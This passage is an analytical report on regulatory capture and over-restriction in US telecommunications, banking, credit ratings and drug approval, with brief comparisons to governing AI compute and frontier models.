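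Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist who commented on the paper, replied that the FCC may have withheld voice mail to press the telephone companies into opening their networks to competitors. If so, the over-restriction was aimed at the incumbent, the opposite of what happened to Hush-A-Phone. There is also some evidence that lighter regulation leads to more new services. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* found that a telephone company in Indiana created new services three times as fast after the state loosened its rules, and that approval delays nearly disappeared.

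### Why mobile telephones came late

Early mobile telephone systems used one powerful transmitter for a whole city, so each call occupied a radio channel for many miles around. As late as 1976, Bell's mobile network in New York could serve only 545 customers. A cellular network divides the city into small areas, or cells, each with a weak transmitter. Cells a few miles apart can use the same channel for different calls, and switching equipment passes a call from one cell to the next as the caller moves.

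According to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, AT&T proposed a large urban mobile system in 1947 and asked for 40 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum. The FCC turned it down. No one could plausibly have built a cellular system before the early 1970s, however. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* explains that the system relied on microprocessors and large software-run switches, both of which were only emerging when AT&T gave the FCC a full technical description in December 1971. *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, therefore dates the start of the delay too early by counting from 1947.

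The FCC had meanwhile reserved most of the suitable spectrum for television. In 1949 it gave television 59.2% of the relevant range and mobile radio 4.7%. It planned for 2,002 television stations, but only 603 were broadcasting by 1962. Broadcasters still fought to keep the empty channels, partly because they hoped to use them later, according to Reason. The FCC did not take 84 MHz back from television until 1970. Together with other available frequencies, this gave mobile radio a block of 115 MHz, including 64 MHz for cellular service.

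The parties then spent twelve years arguing over the details. In 1974 the FCC cut the cellular share to 40 MHz and reserved it for telephone companies. The small radio companies that competed with AT&T in the old mobile service protested, and in 1975 the FCC opened the band to any qualified carrier but still allowed only one system per city. The radio companies sued and lost. They and Motorola, which sold radios to AT&T's competitors, also opposed AT&T's plan for a trial in Chicago. AT&T applied to run the trial in July 1975, got permission in March 1977 and started it in January 1979. The FCC's final order, in 1982, allowed two systems per city with 20 MHz each. Commercial service began in Chicago on 13 October 1983. Japan and the Nordic countries already had it by then.

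Even then the FCC had to choose who would get the licences. It gave one of the two licences in each city to a local telephone company and at first held hearings to compare applicants for the other. Kwerel and Williams, who both worked at the FCC, report in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that the hearings for the 30 largest markets took two years on average. For smaller markets the FCC switched to lotteries. Entering was cheap and a licence was valuable, so the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. The lotteries took more than six years to finish, and many entrants only wanted a licence so they could resell it.

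Capture by AT&T can't explain this delay, since AT&T had asked for the spectrum. Broadcasters, radio companies and Motorola all had something to lose, and delay protected them even if they never won the argument. AT&T could also have pushed harder. It expected about a million cellular subscribers by 1999, and in 1980 its consultants at McKinsey predicted 900,000 by 2000. The actual number in 2000 was over 109 million. King and West, in *Ma Bell's orphan*, put much of the blame on AT&T's leaders for underestimating the value of their own invention. Davis, who had help from people who had worked on AT&T's system, focuses more on the regulators and rivals.

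### What the delay cost

In 1991, Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley made the best-known estimate of the loss from the delay in licensing cellular telephone service, for the consulting firm National Economic Research Associates. They estimated that the ten-year delay cost the US economy about $86 billion, compared with a scenario in which the FCC moved straight from its 1970 decision to licensing, companies got licences in 1972 and service opened in 1973.

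A 1973 launch would have been very fast. AT&T had described its design only at the end of 1971, and it later took almost two years to start its Chicago trial after the FCC approved it. Japan opened the first commercial cellular network in 1979. The United States might have been first, since AT&T had invented the technology, but the timing of launches in other countries better supports a delay of about four years than one of ten.

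Hausman also assumed a ten-year delay but valued it differently. He compared prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993, and estimated that a 10% higher price meant about 5% fewer subscribers. From this he worked out how much more people would have paid than they did. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the annual gain to consumers is

½ × (p₀ − p) × q,

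where p is the price for a year, p₀ is the price at which nobody would subscribe, and q is the number of subscribers. The average bill was about $49 a month. With Hausman's estimate of how demand responds, p₀ is about $97 a month higher. Half of that, for 42 million subscribers over twelve months, comes to roughly $24 billion a year. A curved demand line gave him $50 billion, with a standard error of $23 billion.

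Hausman raised the $24 billion figure to $31 billion because he thought p₀ couldn't be as low as $97 when customers in some cities were already paying $125. But $97 is the gap between p₀ and the average bill, so p₀ itself is about $146 and the correction is unnecessary.

Hausman then estimated how much people lost in 1983 because cellular service had not begun ten years earlier. Using the 1994 subscriber level and assuming higher prices, he calculated a loss of $33.5 billion for that year, or $16.7 billion if demand had been half as large. (He describes the prices as twice as high in his text but 50% higher in his table.) He estimated the loss from the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

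Hausman's estimate is weakest in its comparison between 1983 and 1994. Rosston pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 by 1991, so many fewer people could have afforded one in 1983. He added that under the FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 a single company would have served each city, probably at monopoly prices. The length of the delay matters just as much. Cellular service actually took about four years to reach a million subscribers. If it had started four years earlier and grown at the same pace, it would have had a million subscribers in 1983. At the average benefit of about $575 a year implied by the $24 billion, they would have gained about $0.6 billion that year, a small fraction of Hausman's figure. The full loss would have been larger, because subscriber numbers would have stayed above their actual level for years and the first customers probably valued the service more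 than average.

The economist Ariel Pakes, the paper's other commentator, disliked its statistical method, partly because it left out the products that competed with cellular service. He still found an annual loss of around $20 billion believable, and large enough to justify close scrutiny of the FCC. Hausman had also testified for local telephone companies in a separate dispute with the FCC, but whether his figures are right depends on their assumptions.

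### The FCC's reasons

The official reason for the attachment ban was network safety, but the FCC found that neither the Hush-A-Phone nor the Carterfone caused any damage. Some devices could have, so the FCC kept technical tests when it introduced registration. That risk justified setting a technical standard, but it didn't justify restricting customers to a single supplier.

Another reason was universal service, the goal of an affordable telephone in every home. Regulators kept local rates low partly with money from long-distance calls and rented equipment, and they feared that competitors would take the profitable business and leave the rest. That didn't happen on the scale they feared. The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 91% in 1983, just before the break-up of AT&T, to about 94% ten years later. New subsidies for poor households probably contributed to the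 rise, so it doesn't prove that the old subsidies were useless.

The FCC also regarded cellular service as a natural monopoly, in which one company could serve a city more cheaply than two. AT&T estimated that the changes between 1970 and 1982 raised the cost of the network from about $650 to $1,600 per user, because each system had less spectrum and two companies had to build what one could have built. AT&T was an interested party, but the increase in cost was real. Two companies still managed to operate in the same city, and GAO's *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, later criticised the two-licence arrangement as uncompetitive. The natural-monopoly argument was stronger for local telephone wires, and in 1996 Congress still thought that new companies would need access to the existing network to compete.

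### What courts, antitrust and auctions repaired

Courts corrected the FCC's worst reasoning, but only for companies that could wait for a ruling. Hush-A-Phone spent almost eight years getting one on a plastic cup that made telephone calls more private. In the cellular dispute, the appeals court upheld the FCC in 1976 and warned that choosing one licensee per city would cause long hearings almost everywhere.

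Antitrust law did more to change the incentives. Carter's suit led the FCC to examine the tariff, and the Justice Department's suit ended with the break-up of AT&T on 1 January 1984. The local companies no longer belonged to a manufacturer whose equipment they had reason to favour. However, the decree that broke up AT&T also kept them out of voice mail. It ended AT&T's plan for a single national cellular company too, which made it harder for customers to use their phones in other cities.

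In 1993 Congress let the FCC sell licences at auction, as Allard's *The New Spectrum Auction Law* describes. The licence goes to the highest bidder, so the FCC does not have to compare applicants or process hundreds of thousands of lottery entries. By 1995 the FCC expected the auctioned licences to bring three to six new competitors to each market, and the existing companies were already lowering their prices. An FCC analysis found that companies in New York and Los Angeles that had bought their licences charged no more than rivals that had got theirs free. It found no sign there that companies were passing the cost of a licence on to customers, which some people had feared.

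Auctions determine who gets a licence, but the government still decides how much spectrum to make available and for what uses. Kwerel and Williams estimated that letting one Los Angeles television station use its channel for cellular service would have been worth over $1 billion. For fiscal 2004, a decade after the first auction, the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, put the cost of federal spectrum policy at $77 billion or more.

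### How far the comparison with compute goes

When the FCC refused Hush-A-Phone, it both restricted a new product and protected AT&T. A gatekeeper of shared infrastructure can often do the same, especially if it competes with those seeking access. A cloud company that develops its own AI models would be in AT&T's position if it could refuse to host a rival's model over a danger that nobody else had assessed. Carterfone suggests asking the company to demonstrate the danger and apply the same published test to its own models. Protecting an incumbent and restricting a new service don't always happen together, though, as voice mail shows.

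Compute differs from telephone lines and spectrum in ways that affect how much harm a wrongful refusal does. AT&T's customers had no other network to join, whereas an AI developer can usually try another cloud company unless a government has barred them all from serving it. When a television channel sat empty, the public lost the entire value of the calls it could have carried. Chips are scarce and rarely sit idle, so if a gatekeeper turns one buyer away, another will probably use them, and society loses only the difference in value between the two uses.

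Harm is much harder to test for in AI models than in telephone equipment. A telephone could damage the network in only a few ways, a laboratory could check for each of them, and the owner of a faulty device could unplug it. Engineers have no comparable list of the ways a frontier model could cause harm, and nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public. Waiting for proof of harm before imposing restrictions was a good rule for answering machines, but for some AI models the proof might come too late to be useful.

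## Bank charters, bank examiners and credit ratings

The FCC mostly decided who could attach equipment to a network or use the radio spectrum, whereas American bank regulators both decide who may open a bank and supervise it for as long as it exists. Supervision allows a kind of capture that is hard to see from outside, in which the rules stay strict but supervisors enforce them leniently.

### The disappearance of new banks

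A new bank in the United States needs a charter from a state or from the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). To take insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance* lists 194 new banks and savings institutions in 2006, 31 in 2009, and a total of three from 2012 through 2016.

Economists had long suspected bank regulators of keeping newcomers out. Stigler's 1971 article cited an estimate that the FDIC had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the entry of new banks by 60%. The rules became stricter after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the FDIC began requiring new banks to keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave banks many new duties. Senator Pat Toomey blamed the shortage of new banks on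 this burden.

But interest rates fell almost to zero at about the same time, and low rates hurt new banks more than old ones. An established bank still earns interest on loans it made when rates were higher, but a new bank has no such loans and keeps over a fifth of its assets in funds that earn the short-term rate. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, found a correlation of 0.92 between the short-term rate and new banks' interest margins, compared with 0.27 for large established banks.

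Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of economic conditions, using data on US counties from 1976 to 2013. Their model predicts how many banks will open in a county each year from interest rates, population, incomes and similar conditions. It also includes a term for each major change in banking law, the last of which applies from 2010. Without that last term, the model predicts 136 new banks under the economic conditions of 2006 and 34 under those of 2013. Low rates and weak demand would therefore have reduced the number of new banks by 75% without any change in regulation.

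It doesn't follow that regulation caused the other 25%. When Adams and Gramlich kept the healthy economy of 2006 and turned the 2010 switch on, the model predicted only nine new banks, a fall of 94%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because many would-be founders had two reasons to stay away, and either one would have been enough. If a quarter of founders would go ahead despite the economy, and 6.4% of those despite whatever else changed around 2010, the result is

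136 × 0.25 × 0.064 ≈ 2

new banks a year, which is close to what happened.

Dodd-Frank, the FDIC's longer probation, near-zero interest rates and a new fear of banking as a business all arrived within about two years around 2010, so a variable that switches on in 2010 can't separate their effects. Adams and Gramlich therefore put the effect of regulation alone at anywhere from 0 to 93%. Existing banks, which weren't subject to the rules aimed at new banks, also cut back sharply on opening branches in new areas. This suggests that those rules weren't the only cause.

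Low interest rates may explain much of the original collapse in new bank formation, but they can't explain why it lasted. The Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5% in 2023, yet the FDIC counted six new banks that year, six in 2024 and four in 2025. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, think technology is now the biggest obstacle. People can use a large bank's app from anywhere, so a town without a branch is no longer much of an opportunity for a new bank.

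They estimate that a sizeable cut in both the volume of federal rules and the capital a new bank needs would bring only a few more new banks a year. They give the gain as 13 in one place and five or six in another. From 1960 to 2006, the average was 185 new banks a year. Their model is rough, though. It measures technology by total private spending on information technology, which has grown for decades, so the effect it attributes to technology could come from anything else that changed steadily over the same period. One of its measures of regulation is the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers the whole economy.

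Neither model captures a fall in applications. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists 57 applications for national charters in 2006, of which the agency approved 47. From 2011 to 2015 it lists three applications and two approvals, so the OCC had very few applications to refuse. A bad market could explain the drop, but so could regulators making it known that applying was a waste of money. A count of refusals can't reveal that kind of over-restriction.

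Regulators have since eased their demands, which gives a partial test. Industry advisers told Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) that founders could open a bank with as little as $10 million before the crisis, but regulators later wanted at least $20 million in most cases. Since the start of 2025, the FDIC has approved two banks with less than $20 million. In August 2026, it promised applicants who meet certain conditions a first answer within 120 days (*FDIC overhauls review process for deposit insurance applications*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

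The response so far has been small. Three banks opened in the first quarter of 2026, according to American Banker's *Bank earnings rise in Q1, though margins tightened*, and four in the second (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), already more than in all of 2025. Reosti (2026) reported in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens* on Louisiana's first new bank since 2010, and expected two more banks to open around the country within months. Applications to the OCC rose much faster, from one in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 22 by early August 2026. But most of the 2025 applications were for trust charters, according to Banking Dive, and a trust bank can't take deposits or make loans.

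An earlier round of easing had a similar effect. In his 2025 speech *Remarks at the American Bankers Association Washington Summit*, Travis Hill, then acting head of the FDIC, counted 86 new banks since the start of 2010. Just over half opened between 2019 and 2022, which he credited mostly to changes made by Jelena McWilliams, an earlier head of the agency. He still didn't expect the country to get anywhere near 100 new banks a year again.

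Regulation probably did keep some banks from opening, although far fewer than the raw numbers suggest. Whether that was over-restriction depends on how those banks would have turned out. The FDIC counted 465 bank failures from 2008 to 2012, and it had lengthened the probation because young banks were failing at a higher rate than older ones. Neither Adams and Gramlich nor Jones and colleagues estimate what the missing banks would have been worth to their customers or how many would have collapsed. The case for capture is weaker. Existing banks gained from having fewer competitors, but none of this evidence shows that they asked for the rules that kept competitors out.

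### Examiners who work inside the bank

Teams of government examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks, and people now compare outside evaluators of AI models to these examiners. Examiners on site learn far more about a bank than they could from its filings. They also spend their days among bankers, and on Kwak's account of cultural capture, they would be expected to adopt the bankers' point of view.

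The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervises many of the biggest banks. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former investment banker, to find out what its staff had learned from the financial crisis. Over the summer, he and eight senior New York Fed officers found that examiners were afraid to speak up and that an insistence on consensus watered down findings, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), which republished an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

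One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote to his report. In PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he says that senior officers asked him to remove it and that he refused. The report was confidential, but the commission that investigated the financial crisis obtained it and put it online.

In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that he had found timidity at the New York Fed, but no evidence that it put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He calls this timidity the "weak form" of capture, but it wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to have caused it on purpose.

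Examiners were timid partly because they needed the banks' help. Around 1980, Beim's department at Bankers Trust was selling swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, and the New York Fed asked whether its staff could visit to learn how they worked. After several hours the staff still had only an elementary understanding. Beim argued that an examiner can order a bank to hand over data but has to rely on its goodwill to find out what the data mean, so an examiner who picks fights will get the data without the explanation.

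His report also describes the New York Fed's culture as "too risk-averse", but the risk that worried examiners was to their own careers. If they raised a false alarm, they annoyed the bank and their superiors straight away, whereas a problem they missed might not come to light for years, and by then many other people would have missed it too. Fear of blame can therefore make bank examiners too lenient, even though it tends to make regulators who approve products too strict.

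The best-known evidence of this timidity comes from Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed seven months later. She had secretly recorded her colleagues, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. In them, Mike Silva, the Fed's lead supervisor at Goldman, tells his team that he will press the bank hard over a deal, but when the time comes he behaves very timidly, in Beim's description. Silva already knew Beim's diagnosis, because he had been one of the eight officers on Beim's project.

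Segarra said her superiors had pushed her to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the whistleblower law didn't cover her complaint, without deciding whether the examiners had been too soft. The recordings are good evidence of how one team behaved, but they come from a single examiner in dispute with her employer and can't show how common such behaviour was.

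Silva left in 2013 for GE Capital, a large finance company. Beim urged Congress to bar regulators from working in the industry for three years after they leave, and asked how Silva could not have had such a possibility at the back of his mind. Beim was guessing at Silva's motive, and the facts support the guess only weakly, since going easy on Goldman would have been an indirect way to impress GE Capital.

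Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tested the idea on a much larger scale in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They used public CVs to trace the careers of federal and state bank regulators, and compared their job moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state. Regulators left for the industry more often when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable to banks. An ambitious regulator would then have reason to favour complicated rules, which points towards over-restriction more than capture.

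Their results describe whole states, so they can't rule out that a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank. But they are evidence against the assumption that the revolving door mainly weakens enforcement.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) measures how lenient bank examiners are. This is usually hard to do, because a good rating can result from either a lenient examiner or a sound bank. But federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a timetable fixed by law. The bank can't choose who comes, and both examiners apply the same rules and the same five-point scale. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. When the state examiners returned, they raised some of the ratings again.

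Where state regulators were more lenient than federal regulators, more banks failed, and fewer of the banks that had received government aid repaid it. That suggests the state examiners were too lenient, though the study couldn't measure how many good loans stricter examiners might have discouraged.

Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and, in some cases, their fewer resources. The revolving door didn't explain it. A state official who spares a struggling bank because the town depends on its loans is responding to a real public interest, even if the decision turns out badly. The study is the best evidence in this section that who examines a bank changes the result, but it doesn't establish capture.

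### Silicon Valley Bank and the $50 billion line

Silicon Valley Bank openly asked for a weaker rule, got it, and then failed. Dodd-Frank required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular tests of whether they could survive a crisis. In 2015 the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise that threshold, arguing that his bank's business carried little risk. The bank then had about $40 billion in assets and was growing, so it would soon have reached the threshold.

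In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but the rules it wrote in 2019 were fairly light for a bank like Becker's.

Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology start-ups deposited money raised from investors. It put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Five banks failed that year, at a cost to the insurance fund that the FDIC estimated at $19 billion.

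Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). He first blamed the bank's board and managers, who had failed to manage basic risks, and then the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. The supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and when they found problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, yet supervisors had rated its management satisfactory until 2022.

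Barr also blamed the weaker rules. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors a clear violation to act on. Acting on it wouldn't necessarily have saved the bank, since no ordinary reserve covers the loss of a quarter of all deposits in one day.

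The review's most disputed finding concerns supervisors' attitudes. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's job when the rules changed, denied that his policies were to blame. Barr was judging his predecessor's work as well as his own agency's, and staff accounts of feeling pressure are hard to check. But they match what Beim had heard in New York fourteen years earlier, before anyone had loosened the rules.

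The evidence that this was capture is mixed. The lobbying is on record, and the bank benefited from the change. But many banks wanted a higher threshold, and so did some people with no obvious sympathy for lax rules, including Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after. Frank had also joined the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, though he said he had come to his view before joining the board. Becker sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his company, but its directors have no part in supervision. Nobody has shown that his request changed the law or that his board seat influenced an examiner.

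A threshold of $50 billion may well have been too low for ordinary regional banks, most of which have survived under the lighter rules. Silicon Valley Bank was dangerous because of its uninsured deposits and its bonds, and total assets measure neither, just as training compute doesn't measure what an AI model can do. Its growth was also a problem, because the rules took effect in stages to give the bank time to adjust whenever it crossed a threshold, and it tripled in size in the meantime.

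### Rating agencies with official recognition

Governments sometimes leave part of a regulator's judgment to private companies. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors, who were free to ignore bad ones. In 1936, federal regulators made ratings binding on banks by barring them from buying bonds classed as speculative in the recognised rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, to stop brokers from using favourable ratings bought from a new firm.

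The SEC recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch at once but didn't publish criteria for anyone else. According to the economist Lawrence White's *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), it admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC had a sensible reason for wanting a list, and there is little sign that the agencies designed it. But they benefited from it, because a company selling bonds now needed their ratings even if investors had stopped believing them.

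In the early 1970s the agencies had also begun to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead of the investors who read the ratings. Moody's switched a few years before S&P, which created something close to an experiment on whether it matters who pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match, and they rose for the bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

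The conflict of interest became much more serious with mortgage securities. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the pool in layers. In a $100 million pool, the owners of the bottom layer might take the first $20 million of losses, so the top $80 million lost nothing unless losses passed 20%. That top layer is very safe if borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce, but much less safe if house prices fall everywhere and borrowers default together. The rating therefore depended on an assumption about how closely defaults were linked, and few buyers could check that assumption.

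According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011), Moody's gave its top rating of triple-A to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities rated triple-A that year. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are related securities that pool layers of other debts, and found that one leading agency often made the triple-A layer larger than its own model supported. The adjustments were largest where the model had allowed the smallest triple-A layer, and the securities with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most.

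An honest mistake could explain part of this. House prices hadn't fallen nationwide in the decades the agencies' data covered, and plenty of investors with no fees at stake also lost money by assuming they wouldn't. But honest mistakes don't easily explain why the errors so regularly favored the issuer.

Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation either, because companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up far better. White points to two differences between the markets. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so no single one matters much to an agency, whereas a handful of investment banks brought most of the mortgage deals, and each could take many future deals to a competitor. Outsiders can also read a company's accounts, but the mortgage products were too complicated for them to judge.

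Credit ratings provide stronger evidence of capture than the other banking episodes, although the captured judges were private firms whose opinions had legal force. Admitting more agencies as a remedy may make the problem worse as long as issuers choose who rates them. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the years in which Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained ground, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

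## Drug approval since 1962

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. People who want the government to license AI models often cite the FDA as the example to follow. Economists have measured wrongful approvals and refusals more carefully for medicines than for telephones or banks, because there are usually records of the number of new drugs and the harm they do.

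### What the 1962 law changed

Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. If it didn't, the company could start selling. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the high prices companies were charging for new drugs that did little good. His bill might well have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market, but about 20,000 Americans had taken it in an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

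*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) points out that the old law had therefore been strong enough to keep thalidomide off the market. The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which Congress passed unanimously in October 1962, went much further. A company now had to prove with well-controlled studies that its drug worked, and the FDA could change or stop tests on people. The amendments also removed the 180-day limit, so a company that heard nothing had to keep waiting. The FDA could now block a product by doing nothing, as the FCC had been able to do with Hush-A-Phone.

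A company today first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then notifies the FDA that it wants to test the drug on people. The FDA has 30 days to block the trials. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The company then submits its data, and FDA staff reanalyse them, sometimes with advice from an outside committee. The FDA either approves the drug or writes to the company explaining why not. The approved label limits what the company may claim about the drug. After approval, the company has to report side effects, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

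### The drug lag

Far fewer new drugs reached patients after the law changed. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. But the number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, so the industry may have been running out of easy discoveries.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared under the old law. His model, fitted to the years from 1948 to 1962, predicts the number from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. It explains nearly all of the fall after 1959 and predicts a recovery to about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments. But the model rests on 15 years of data, and none of its variables measures scientific opportunity, so it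 couldn't have detected a shortage of discoveries that began in the 1960s.

Comparing the United States with Britain partly avoids this problem, since British companies drew on the same science. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", collected the figures. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. The ratio fell by 54%, somewhat less than the 66% shortfall in Peltzman's model for the same years. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the damage, because British companies dropped some drugs that they couldn't afford to get approved in America. But Americans also missed some harmful British drugs. Practolol, a heart drug launched in Britain in 1970, damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it.

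The loss of new drugs harmed patients only if those drugs would have worked. Peltzman assumed that doctors learn from experience when a drug doesn't work, so sales of useless drugs should have fallen in the years after launch. Sales of pre-1962 drugs held up well, which suggests that few were useless. He estimated that a typical year's new drugs before the amendments gave patients $43 million of benefit in their first year on the market, after allowing for price, and wasted only $0.4 million of their money. If the benefits lasted 15 years, one year's new drugs were worth $397 million before the amendments and $67 million afterwards, so the amendments cost consumers about $330 million a year. If the benefits never ended, the cost was about $400 million a year. This was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

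This reasoning is weak for illnesses that get better by themselves. Most people recover from a cold, so a useless cold remedy can keep a good reputation for decades. In the 1960s government contractors tested the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024). The FDA counts "literally thousands" of prescription items that have since left the market for lack of evidence or had their labels changed. Many of these were probably combinations or copies of older drugs, which Peltzman left out of his main estimate. Even so, it's hard to believe waste was as small as he thought.

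Peltzman checked his result against the choices of experts. Hospitals often have committees that decide which drugs to stock. One year after launch, drugs introduced before 1962 had about 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals but less than 6% inside, which could suggest that the committees were avoiding bad drugs. But by the fourth year the hospital share had risen to almost 12%, and Peltzman concluded that the hospitals had just been slow to adopt the new drugs.

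Carpenter and colleagues argue that proof that drugs work may also make doctors and patients more willing to try new ones. Peltzman acknowledges in a footnote that certification could in principle raise demand by more than it raises costs, which would lead to more new drugs. That clearly didn't happen in the 1960s, but trust could take longer than eight years to build.

More importantly, the article leaves out drug safety, though Peltzman dealt with it elsewhere. Preventing even one more disaster like thalidomide would offset a good deal of lost innovation. Based on the British figures, the amendments probably deprived patients of some useful drugs, but Peltzman's dollar estimate is much less certain.

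### User fees and deadlines

By the early 1990s, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review an application, and other countries approved 70% of new medicines first. These figures come from *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the user fees Congress introduced in response. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to deciding most applications by a deadline.

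Median approval times are now 12 months for ordinary drugs and 8 months for priority ones, and about 70% of new medicines reach the United States first. The Chamber attributes this entirely to the fees. They probably explain much of it, but in 1992 the FDA also began approving some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, which shortened the trials as well.

An agency that depends on fees from the companies it judges has a reason to keep them happy. The law limits this danger in several ways. The FDA keeps a company's fee even if it refuses the drug, and a refusal meets the review deadline as well as an approval does. The fees must add to public funding, not replace it. A drug company also can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, whereas banks that disliked a rating on their mortgage securities could go to another rating agency. The industry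 has influence mainly because the law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its next set of commitments with companies before Congress votes. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The new terms would cover 2028 to 2032, and an FDA official expects Congress to renew the law whatever the effect of the 2026 elections (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

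Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, weighed the benefits of the extra speed against its harms. They estimated that earlier access to drugs brought patients and companies a total benefit equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They deliberately overestimated the harm by blaming the fee law for all the life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted under it and that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. That came to 56,000 life-years, less than half the lowest estimate of the benefit.

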